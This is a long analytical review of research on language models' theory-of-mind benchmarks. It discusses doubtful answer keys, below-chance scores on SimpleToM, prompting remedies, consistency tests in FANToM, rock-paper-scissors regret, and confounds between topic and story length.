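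Extra demands on the model are a weaker explanation for GPT-4's errors in the transparent-container story. If GPT-4 had simply lost track of the story, its answers should have been closer to guesses, which would be right about 50% of the time, but it was right only 20% of the time. Some bias towards the label must be involved too. One of the longest versions in SCALPEL also had the highest accuracy, and Nickel and colleagues found that irrelevant detail made little difference under direct prompting.

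Which demands count as unrelated to theory of mind is also disputed. Knowing what "transparent" means is knowledge about materials, but knowing that people usually recognise what they look at is closer to theory of mind itself. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* cites research in which young children understood how people's knowledge depends on what they can see. GPT-4 improved when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents, but not when it explained the material, so the failure SCALPEL found is hard to dismiss as the result of an unrelated demand.

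Getachew and Saparov also separated mental-state reasoning from general difficulty by asking two questions about the same story, using 100 stories of 100 events each. One question asked, for example, "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matched question had the same answer but didn't mention anyone's thoughts. It asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. A third version replaced the people with objects that an unnamed force moved around.

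All the models did much worse on the belief question, including GPT-5.4, which beat GPT-4 on it by only 9 points. Most of them did about equally well whether the matched question was about people or objects, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with objects. Keeping track of people is therefore not the main difficulty for most of these models.

The match is imperfect, though. The question about Alice's movements specifies which meeting to look for, while the model has to work this out for the belief question. Some of the gap may come from this extra search. GPT-5.4 also missed 19 of the matched questions but got the belief question right on 10 of those stories, which would be odd if answering the matched question were simply one step towards answering the belief question.

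Length clearly caused some of the errors on these long stories. R1 often ran out of space for its reasoning before it reached an answer, and the scoring counted this as a failure. People can handle the stories, since twelve students with no previous knowledge of the task averaged 96% on StorySim's belief questions.

*XToM* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses a similar check to classify errors. If a model answers a factual question about the story correctly but gets the mental-state question wrong, that counts as a theory-of-mind error. If it gets both wrong, that counts as a language-understanding error. Theory-of-mind errors made up a substantial share of every model's errors. But a factual question can also be easier in other ways, so a model that answers it correctly has read the story but may still have missed the mental-state question for some reason other than theory of mind.

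### Items with doubtful answers

An answer key can also be wrong or too confident, which is a real possibility for the two hardest items in the study by de Haan and colleagues. While Adu is out, Lin moves his flower to a suitcase in one story and to an aquarium in the other. The key assumes that Adu sees the flower in its new place when he comes back.

The story does not say that Adu sees the flower, and the phrase "look for" in the question suggests that he has not, because people rarely look for something in plain view. The answer to the other question, where Adu thinks the flower is, changes once he notices it. The story also says that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. He could see where the flower is now without knowing that it was moved, but a reader may reasonably take the sentence as a hint that his belief is out of date.

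That sentence can't be the only cause of the errors, because it also appears in the story where Lin phones Adu about the move, and the models did well on that one. But that story also states that Adu believes Lin, so, as with the recognition sentence in SCALPEL, the models don't have to infer what he could learn from looking.

De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because these edits are simple only for someone who can picture the scene. This explanation, that the models missed an everyday inference, may be right. But they did not test the items on people, so we don't know how many would choose the suitcase. Both answers are defensible as the stories are written, so the low scores are weak evidence of a failure of theory of mind. Restoring Ullman's line about looking around the room would make the expected answer much easier to defend.

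Wording can bias a reader in other stories too. In Shapira and colleagues' story about a mislabelled hard drive, the label "confusingly" reads "video files". The boss tells a new engineer to ignore the label, so the correct answer, according to the answer key, is that she believes the drive holds audio. Hu and colleagues argue that "confusingly" prepares the reader for a confused character. Even mentioning that a character reads a label can make the label seem important, because writers usually include details for a reason.

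Researchers have also found errors in the larger benchmarks. Some second-order questions in ToMi had wrong labels, which the version used in *Think Twice* (2023) corrects. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) also reports that ToMi's stories did not always make clear which room a container was in. A reader would naturally assume that a pantry is in the kitchen. In one example, that assumption makes "pantry" the sensible answer, but the answer key gives "basket" regardless of what the containers are. The remedy was to add a sentence giving each container's location.

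Automatic labels of who perceives what can be wrong too. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) reports that a program marked a character's private opinion about an object as known to everyone in the same place. A benchmark built on such labels would penalise a model for correctly answering that the other characters don't know the opinion.

BigToM has more serious problems. Kim and colleagues found incoherent stories and wrong answers, so they sampled 600 items and had 510 people check them. Only 249 items, or 41.5%, reached more than 90% agreement. This is a strict standard, so some of the rest may have been difficult rather than wrong. GPT-4o scored 98% on the items that remained, which may be partly because the check removed hard items along with faulty ones. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) later dropped 50 BigToM questions, 4% of those it started with, because the stories left out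 the event that the answer key depended on.

The effect of a faulty key on a score is easy to calculate for questions with two options. If a model gives the truly correct answer to a share a of the questions, and the key marks the wrong option on a share e of them at random, the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 4% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, and a model that was right 80% of the time would score 77.6%. The better model loses more, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18.4. The effect can be much larger in a small test. Four of the fourteen questions that de Haan and colleagues scored have doubtful answers, which could change a model's score by up to 29 points.

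## Asking about a belief, an action or a judgement

A model's accuracy can also change when the story stays the same and only the question changes. Gu and colleagues designed SimpleToM to measure this. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The awareness question asks whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The behaviour question asks whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The judgement question says that she paid without reporting the mould and asks whether that was reasonable. The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay and that paying was reasonable.

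In all 1,147 stories, the first sentence gives a fact that the character has no way of noticing, and the second describes what the character does. Gu and colleagues kept words such as "sees" and "believes" out of the stories, so the tested model has to infer the character's ignorance from everyday knowledge, for example, that nobody can see into a sealed can. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the stories. Three annotators checked that the fact was unusual, that the character was unlikely to notice it, and that one of the two possible actions made sense only if the character knew the fact, and the other only if the character didn't.

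Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. The table gives the accuracy of seven, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% ± 2.8 | 7.6% ± 1.5 | 29.1% ± 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% ± 1.9 | 38.5% ± 2.8 | 54.6% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% ± 1.2 | 49.5% ± 2.9 | 15.3% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% ± 0.8 | 67.0% ± 2.7 | 24.9% ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% ± 0.7 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 40.0% ± 2.8 |
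| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% ± 0.9 | 73.8% ± 2.5 | 65.8% ± 2.7 |
| o1-preview | 95.6% ± 1.2 | 84.1% ± 2.1 | 59.5% ± 2.8 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but it predicted the matching action only 64.4% of the time and called that action reasonable 40.0% of the time. Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's o1, released three months after o1-preview, scored 58.8% on behaviour and 32.5% on judgement. Raising its reasoning effort added about one percentage point to each score.

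Chung and colleagues tested newer models on 891 SimpleToM questions in October 2026 but reported only overall accuracy, which was 49.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and 67.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the three question types were equally common and Luna answered every awareness question correctly, it averaged about 25% on the other two types. The two studies' figures are hard to compare, though, because the same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in the first study and 55.2% in the second.

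### Scores below chance

Each question has two options, so a model that guessed on all 1,147 judgement questions would almost always score between 47% and 53%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, which means it usually favoured the wrong answer. A short calculation shows how often. Suppose a model works out the right answer for a share r of the stories, applies a mistaken rule to a share m, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

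S = r + (1 − r − m)/2, which gives m = 1 − 2S + r.

Since r can't be negative, GPT-4o must have applied a mistaken rule to at least 69% of the stories. For Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 10.0%, the share is at least 80%.

A score near 50% is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's 49.5% on behaviour could come from guessing or, since its accuracy differs widely between everyday situations, from getting some stories reliably right and others reliably wrong. Llama 3.1 8B does seem to be guessing on judgement. It got the behaviour right and the judgement wrong on 17% of the stories, as expected if the two answers were unrelated.

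Confident errors are another sign that models are not guessing. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability. Chung and colleagues found that 34.9% of the SimpleToM answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong. On ToMATO, another benchmark, Jev was this confident about a similar share of its answers, but only 1.8% of them were wrong.

The mistaken rule is probably to answer from the facts of the story instead of from what the character knows. In another SimpleToM story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, explaining that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would be worried about safety.

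People who know something find it hard to reason as if they didn't, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure when models play characters. In 96 new scenes, the net use of facts the character could not have known was 74.7 percentage points when the facts came from speech the character did not hear and 72.0 when they came from other people's private messages.

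But the curse of knowledge doesn't affect every task. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) tested GPT-5 on a version of the unexpected-transfer task that psychologists use to measure this bias in people. GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% probability to the answer that matched the character's belief in every condition. A moved object may be a strong hint to think about beliefs, while mouldy crisps may be a hint to think about food safety.

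One weakness of SimpleToM is that the character is unaware in every story. A model could therefore score well on awareness by habitually answering "no", and a model inclined to disapprove of anything involving mould or snakes would do badly on judgement whatever it had worked out about the character. Gu and colleagues used only false beliefs because a true belief and the facts lead to the same answer. That justifies including false beliefs, but stories in which Mary knows about the mould would still have been useful controls, as in Kosinski's study.

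### Reminders and other remedies

A model that can tell that Mary is unaware may only need to be prompted to use that knowledge. The simplest remedy Gu and colleagues tried was to leave the awareness question and the model's answer in the prompt before asking the next question. They also tried general instructions, which told the model to consider everyone's mental state (in the system prompt) or to think step by step. More specific instructions added that it should think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. The table shows the effect on judgement.

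| Remedy | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| System prompt, general | 14.9% | 9.9% | 27.1% |
| System prompt, specific | 20.5% | 15.4% | 52.2% |
| Step by step, general | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder of own awareness answer | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Step by step, specific | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
| Step by step, specific, with reminder | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

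The reminder worked better for behaviour, where it raised all three models' scores above 82%. But with the reminder, Llama 3.1 8B's judgement score fell from 54.6% to 27.2%.

General advice to reason helped little because a model can reason at length about the wrong thing, as GPT-4o did about the snake. Once the instruction mentioned awareness, GPT-4o noted that the neighbour knew nothing about the snake and predicted an offer of help. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory-of-mind tasks into two steps: deciding whether to think about mental states, and then reasoning about them correctly. The results fit a failure at the first step. The remedies that worked best made this decision for the model, so a high score with them is little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

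The reminder both supplies an answer and signals that awareness matters. Chung and colleagues tried to separate these two effects for Jev. Most of Jev's gain came from being shown a related question, while the effect of the predicted mental state varied by task.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested remedies on three smaller open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and the reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Training a small set of added weights on one answered question before each test question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered question as an example raised behaviour to 66.0% but lowered judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%, a loss that an average of the two scores would have hidden.

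Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. Models may be unable to infer what follows from a mental state, or they may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The gains favour the second explanation, though an answered example can also teach the model something new or reveal which answer tends to be right. The first explanation remains possible on DynToM, a benchmark where characters' mental states change from scene to scene. Even with a table of every character's mental states in the prompt, accuracy was only 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 22.0% for Llama.

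### Two readings of "reasonable"

A more charitable explanation for the low judgement scores may be that "reasonable" is ambiguous. It can mean sensible given what Mary knew, as the answer key requires, or sensible given the facts, and buying mouldy crisps is not sensible. The question encourages the second reading by contrasting paying with reporting the mould, as though Mary had chosen between them.

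Gu and colleagues tried other question wordings, such as whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, and other answer options, such as "irresponsible". Three strong models never scored above 30% on any of them, and the paper concludes that the wording does not explain the low scores. But all the question wordings it lists keep the contrast with reporting the mould, and none asks whether the action was reasonable given what Mary knew, so this test does not rule out the second reading. Instructing models to consider awareness improved scores, but that result fits both explanations, because the instruction would help both a model that had failed to apply its own inference and one that had read the question differently.

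One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was marked as an error but is defensible. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who doesn't know this invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude considered whether the coworker knew about the bite, then called the behaviour unreasonable because one shouldn't assume enthusiasm "regardless of awareness of the specific issue". The three annotators had checked the actions but were not asked whether the actions were reasonable.

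People seem to read the question as intended. Gu and colleagues gave fifty of the stories to human participants, whose accuracy stayed high on all three questions and dropped far less than the models'. The second reading also can't explain the behaviour scores, because the question of what Mary will do next has only one sensible reading and GPT-4o got it right about half the time. The drop from awareness to behaviour is probably a real failure to use an inference, while some of the further drop to judgement may come from an ambiguous word.

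### Several questions about one fact

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests consistency differently, by asking six forms of question that all depend on who knows a particular fact. It uses 256 small-talk conversations, written by a language model, in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever.

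| Form | Example | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text |
| Belief | The same question | Choice of two |
| Answerability | Who knows what breed Linda's dog is? | List of names |
| Answerability | Does David know what breed it is? | Yes or no, for each person |
| Information access | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List of names |
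| Information access | Linda has a golden retriever. Does Sally know this? | Yes or no, for each person |

A list counts as correct only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else. Kim and colleagues also report a stricter score, in which a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a set correctly. They call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some question forms correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

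The strict score depends on both the number of errors and how they are spread across sets. If a model gets each of five forms right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the sets. If all its errors fall in the same sets, it completes 90%. People's errors mostly fell in the same sets. They scored 90.6% on the answerability questions and 90.6% on the information-access questions, and completed 87.5% of the sets. GPT-4 completed at most 26.6% in 2023, even with step-by-step reasoning. The comparison slightly favours people, who did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions.

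Models have improved since then. In a 2026 re-run, GPT-5.5 completed 67.4% of the question sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each completed more than 60%. The re-run used 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, sampled to keep the original mix, and a language model graded the answers in place of the original matching rules. GPT-5.5 is probably still behind people, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the human score comes from only 32 sets and has a 95% interval of about 72% to 95%.

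The newer models still did much better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing who knew something. This difference can't be attributed to the subject of the question alone, because the type of answer changes too. Models both overestimated and underestimated what characters knew. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as though he had heard it. GPT-5.5 sometimes left people out of a list because they had not explicitly confirmed that they knew. At least one answer key was also doubtful. Nina joins a conversation, and Collin greets her as Elena, who had been there earlier. According to the key, Collin believes Nina missed what he told Elena, but he seems to think Nina is Elena.

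### Predicting a player and responding to one

None of these questions requires the model to interact with the agents it is asked about. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks are "broken" for this reason. They distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that agent). We can usually assume that a person who can predict an opponent's move will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found that this assumption fails for language models.

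Their simplest test is a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Separate prompts ask the model for its own move and for a prediction of the opponent's. Riemer and colleagues measure adaptation by regret, the amount by which a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

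Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the player earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play has an expected regret of 1. The last column of the table shows the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
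|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move almost perfectly but played little better than at random. Mixing the three moves evenly is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent because it can't be exploited, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row. The distilled version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, played very well but predicted badly. Its advantage in play disappeared against an opponent that reacted to its moves, and its regret rose to 0.906.

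Telling Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move reduced its regret but did not eliminate it. Regret fell from 0.444, when the model was asked directly for a move, to 0.238. It fell further to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward, and to 0.103 when Riemer and colleagues also removed the table of payoffs. The simple program did better than Llama in every case, without any of this help.

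This last result also weakens the case for calling regret a measure of theory of mind. Once a model is told that the opponent will play rock, it has nothing left to infer about the opponent, so its remaining errors must come from handling the payoffs or the long record of earlier rounds. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the result shows that a high prediction score is poor evidence of how a model will act.

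The reasoning model o1-preview was much better than people at persuading another player when it was told what that player knew and wanted, but worse when it had to ask. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had 124 people and several models try to persuade a scripted player to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. When persuaders could see what the player knew and wanted, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. When they had to ask, people succeeded 29% of the time, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. People asked about everything the player knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

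## Differences between topics and kinds of mental state

A model's SimpleToM scores also differ from one everyday situation to another. The strongest models score near 100% on awareness in almost all situations, but their behaviour and judgement scores vary widely.

### Ten everyday situations

The table shows how many stories Gu and colleagues kept of the 360 they had generated for each situation.

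| Situation | Stories kept | Example of a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Food in a grocery shop | 168 | A carton of milk has gone bad |
| Container with a brand label | 164 | A KFC bag holds yoghurt |
| Container for personal belongings | 142 | A school bag holds a new toy |
| Product with a misleading label | 139 | Ordinary fruit carries an "organic" label |
| Healthcare product | 130 | A new drug has unreported side effects |
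| Service business | 119 | A chef has not cleaned the wok for days |
| Second-hand goods | 99 | A fridge sometimes makes a loud noise |
| Unseen misconduct | 87 | A pupil on another floor cheats in an exam |
| Locked device or account | 62 | Someone has forgotten a utility bill |
| Body feature under clothing | 37 | Someone has a scar on their stomach |

Models predicted behaviour best in the stories about healthcare products, where their behaviour scores came close to their awareness scores. In one of these stories, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but promotes it to an athlete to earn a commission. The correct prediction is that the athlete will buy the cream. Models did well on such predictions but still tended to call the purchase unreasonable.

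Healthcare products make up 11% of the stories. If GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly in 95% of those, it must have averaged about 44% on the other nine situations to get its overall behaviour score of 49.5%.

Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more sensitive to health and drug topics, but it is not obvious why this would lead a model to predict that the athlete buys a harmful cream. The story's wording may matter more. It states that the therapist knows about the substance and promotes the cream anyway for money, which strongly hints that the athlete doesn't know. The story about mouldy crisps has no such hint. A researcher could test this by keeping the therapist and the commission but replacing the cream with a tennis racket that breaks the rules of the sport.

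Judgement scores followed a different pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did better on the two kinds of container than on other situations, though their scores were still low. Gu and colleagues also conjecture that this is because these stories resemble the Smarties test. Another possibility is that some of the hidden contents, such as yoghurt, are harmless, so a model that judges anything dangerous negatively would be less likely to do so here.

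Gu and colleagues' stories could be used to test this second explanation. For each set of people and objects, a model wrote mild, standard and severe versions of the hidden fact and left the second sentence unchanged. In the example they gave the model, a bag of crisps contains mouldy crisps in the mild version, a dead cockroach in the standard version and several fried rats in the severe one. The right answers are the same in all three. If disapproval of danger causes the errors, accuracy should fall as severity rises. Gu and colleagues leave this comparison to later work. To support that work, they also had two models rate every story for harm and unethical conduct.

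The smallest categories allow only rough comparisons. A score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points with 168 stories, but ±16 points with 37.

### Labelling what a belief is about

OmniToM divides content more finely because Bawatneh and colleagues label individual beliefs instead of whole stories. Its 895 stories come with 22,343 statements, each with seven labels. About a third of the statements are facts from the narration, and the rest are beliefs that characters hold.

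| Label | What it records | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Order | How deeply beliefs are nested | 0 (a narrated fact), 1, 2, 3 |
| Truth status | Whether the story supports the statement | True, false, unknown |
| Knowledge access | Who has the information | Private, shared, public |
| Representation | Whether the story states it | Explicit, implicit |
| Content type | What it is about | Eight options, listed below |
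| Mental source | How the character came to believe it | Narration, perception, memory, testimony, inference, imagination, unknown |
| Context | Any special circumstance | Deceptive, temporal, counterfactual, neutral |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements and labels. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it because it matched human annotators most closely on 21 trial stories. The models under test then labelled the same statements without seeing any examples. The next table gives their accuracy on content type.

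| Content type | Statements | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or event | 8,457 | 95.3% | 90.2% | 73.2% |
| Knowledge or belief | 3,573 | 89.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Contents or physical state | 3,211 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 73.6% |
| Desire or intention | 2,484 | 79.2% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Location | 1,270 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Trait or value | 1,156 | 92.8% | 88.7% | 13.7% |
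| Identity or relation | 1,144 | 89.3% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Emotion | 1,048 | 70.2% | 75.2% | 54.5% |

All three models were better at labelling statements about knowledge than statements about emotions. But these scores measure how well a model sorts statements into categories. A model can correctly infer that somebody dislikes parties and still label this an emotion when the reference label is trait or value. Llama's 13.7% on traits and values is therefore weak evidence that it can't reason about character. The reference labels are also imperfect, since Claude's content labels matched the human ones only 84.6% of the time on the trial stories, its lowest agreement across the seven labels.

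A high score on the context label can mean very little. Of the 22,343 statements, 20,514 are neutral, 1,034 involve deception, 721 are temporal (meaning outdated or recalled beliefs) and 74 are counterfactual. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 91.54% when averaged across stories. The last column of the next table gives each of the four options equal weight.

| Model | Published score | Neutral | Deceptive | Temporal | Counterfactual | Equal weights |
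|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 91.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Mistral Large | 93.0% | 98.8% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 7.1% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | 95.4% | 68.3% | 39.3% | 13.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 99.1% | 17.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 86.6% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 37.1% | 72.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower published score than the program that always answers "neutral", but it identified nearly all the deception. Llama 3.3 scored 91.7% but recognised none of the outdated beliefs, the kind of belief the Sally-Anne test depends on.

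### Listing beliefs and answering questions

Before the labelling task, OmniToM has models read a story and list its facts and the characters' beliefs. GPT-5 judges which of a model's statements match the reference list. Precision, P, is the share of the model's statements that match, and recall, R, is the share of the reference list that the model found. The score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

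Bawatneh and colleagues also gave the models ToMBench's multiple-choice questions about the same stories, so the two tasks can be compared by type of story. Scalar implicature, one of the types below, concerns what people convey with words such as "some", which usually suggests "not all".

| Type of story | Stories | Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, listing | Gemma 3 27B, questions | Gemma 3 27B, listing |
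|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting | 100 | 99.0% | 55.1 | 51.0% | 45.5 |
| False belief | 97 | 91.4% | 71.6 | 59.8% | 72.4 |
| Strange stories | 207 | 88.4% | 60.2 | 59.7% | 55.8 |
| Ambiguous stories | 98 | 84.2% | 54.3 | 58.7% | 48.7 |
| Faux pas | 142 | 77.0% | 62.1 | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Persuasion | 97 | 65.0% | 64.8 | 45.4% | 56.7 |
| Scalar implicature | 154 | 62.7% | 63.7 | 35.1% | 68.8 |

The hardest type of story depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on questions about hints, answering 99% correctly, but second worst at listing the beliefs in those stories. Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B did worst on questions about scalar implicature but second best at listing the beliefs in those stories.

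Gemma also ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs, with an average of 58.0, but last at answering questions, with 54.0%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which came last at listing, answered 60.8% of the questions correctly. (Using a different judge or reference list changes the listing scores but leaves the broad order similar.)

Bawatneh and colleagues suggest that differences between types of story help explain why the two rankings disagree. That can't be the main reason for Gemma's low rank, because Gemma had the lowest question score of the nine models on all seven types. Gemma may have had trouble choosing from a list of options, whatever the story was about. A model can also list most of the beliefs in a story but miss the one that a question depends on.

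### Explicit and indirect messages

OmniToM's representation label separates explicit beliefs, which the story states, from implicit ones, which the reader has to infer. Most models labelled the explicit beliefs more accurately. Qwen3 32B, for example, was right on 97.8% of explicit beliefs and 34.9% of implicit ones, while the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11 points.

In *SI-Bench*, Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) found a similar difference in real conversations. They took 312 Chinese dialogues from a social networking app, each ending with a message that is awkward to answer, and sorted these messages into twelve situations. Eight models explained the other person's motive, its cause and the person's emotional attitude, then chose an aim and a strategy for the reply. Three graduate students rated each part of this reasoning as wrong (0), correct but superficial (5) or insightful (10).

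Four of the five situations with the highest average ratings were open challenges, such as asking someone to prove their worth or doubting they are who they claim to be. The four lowest-rated were euphemism, irony or sarcasm, ambiguity, and vagueness. Huang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the surface meaning of a message.

The rating scale may also explain part of this result. To earn a 10 for motive, a model had to identify a deep or unspoken one. But Huang and colleagues define ambiguous and vague messages as ones whose intent is uncertain, and say that the best response is to seek clarification. A model that correctly said the motive was unclear might therefore get a low rating. This objection applies less to euphemism and sarcasm, where the speaker has a definite meaning. The human expert in the study also averaged only 5.7 out of 10 on motive, compared with 8.0 for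 Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these ratings may reward thorough written explanations as well as understanding.

### Intentions, alternatives and moral choices

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of reasoning with video in *SocialReasonBench*. Their 532 questions are about clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game whose storyline depends on the player's choices. Each question has six options, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The table shows accuracy for people and for three of the eight models.

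| Question about | Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's intention | 74 | 93.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| What a character will do next | 78 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| A character's emotion | 120 | 90.8% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| A change in a relationship | 94 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 55.3% | 33.0% |
| What caused an outcome | 95 | 86.3% | 70.5% | 55.8% | 37.9% |
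| What would have happened otherwise | 50 | 88.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| A moral dilemma | 21 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The drop in models' accuracy from the first three categories to the questions about causes and alternatives is fairly well supported. The first three categories have 272 questions in total and the other two have 145, and Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant drop for six of the eight models. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two exceptions. People's accuracy fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

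GPT-4o received 32 still images from each clip without sound, while Gemini and Qwen received the full video with sound. Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy by about 6 points, with the largest losses on questions about causes and emotions. Some of GPT-4o's difficulty with causes may therefore come from missing dialogue. Missing dialogue can't explain why Qwen, which had the sound, scored 35 points lower on causes than on intentions.

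The answer key for questions about alternatives comes from another branch of the game. In one clip, an agent can send away a police helicopter or keep it there. GPT-4o reasoned that the wind from its rotors would cause trouble if it stayed, but in the game, keeping the helicopter makes another character more agitated. GPT-4o's answer might be sensible in real life, though people usually chose the option that matched the game.

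The moral questions support almost no conclusion. GPT-4o got 6 of the 21 right, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 50%. The answer counted as correct is the one most players of the game chose, so a model could give a well-reasoned moral answer and be marked wrong because it was unpopular. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about moral reasoning from this category.

### Why a gap may not come from the topic

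All these comparisons are between different stories, and stories on different topics usually differ in other ways too. For example, OmniToM's persuasion stories average 12 statements each, and its ambiguous stories average 47. The answer key may also be less certain for some categories than others, as with vague messages.

Suppose a model gets 90% of short stories and 60% of long ones right, whatever their topic. If 80% of the stories about shopping are short, it will score 84% on them. If only 20% of the stories about friendship are short, it will score 66% on those. The 18-point gap comes entirely from story length, though it could be mistaken for a weakness in reasoning about friendship. A researcher who notices the difference in length can compare stories of similar length, but other differences may be harder to notice or measure.

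Quality checks can add to the problem. Gu and colleagues kept 47% of the stories about groceries but only 10% of those about body features, so the remaining body-feature stories may be unusually clear examples of their type.

Topics also differ in how much a reader's general knowledge helps. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, using stories about real animals, invented animals, physical events and people's mental states. In one story about real animals, the reader has to explain why a small chicken has lost its feathers, which is easy for anyone who knows that stronger chickens attack weaker ones. In one about invented animals, "floots" climb mountains so high that they become drowsy from lack of oxygen, and the reader has to work out how scavengers that climb badly can eat them without hunting.

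A human rater scored each answer from 0 to 2. Thirty students averaged 1.52 on the invented animals and GPT-4o averaged 1.43, while both averaged at least 1.84 on every other type. The four older or smaller models did best on real animals, followed by physical events, mental states and invented animals. The invented-animal stories involved no mental states and gave the models little general knowledge to draw on, so the models' lower scores on mental states than on real animals don't by themselves show a special problem with mental states. The invented-animal stories may also need more steps of reasoning, so knowledge is probably not the only difference.

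Babarczy and colleagues also edited the stories to test how much the number of clues matters. They removed repeated clues, mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect, but left the question unchanged. For Google's Gemma 2, the odds of a higher score fell to about an eighth of their original value, while students and GPT-4o showed no significant decline. A category whose stories repeat their clues would therefore look easier for some models, even if its topic made no difference.

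### Changing the content and keeping the structure

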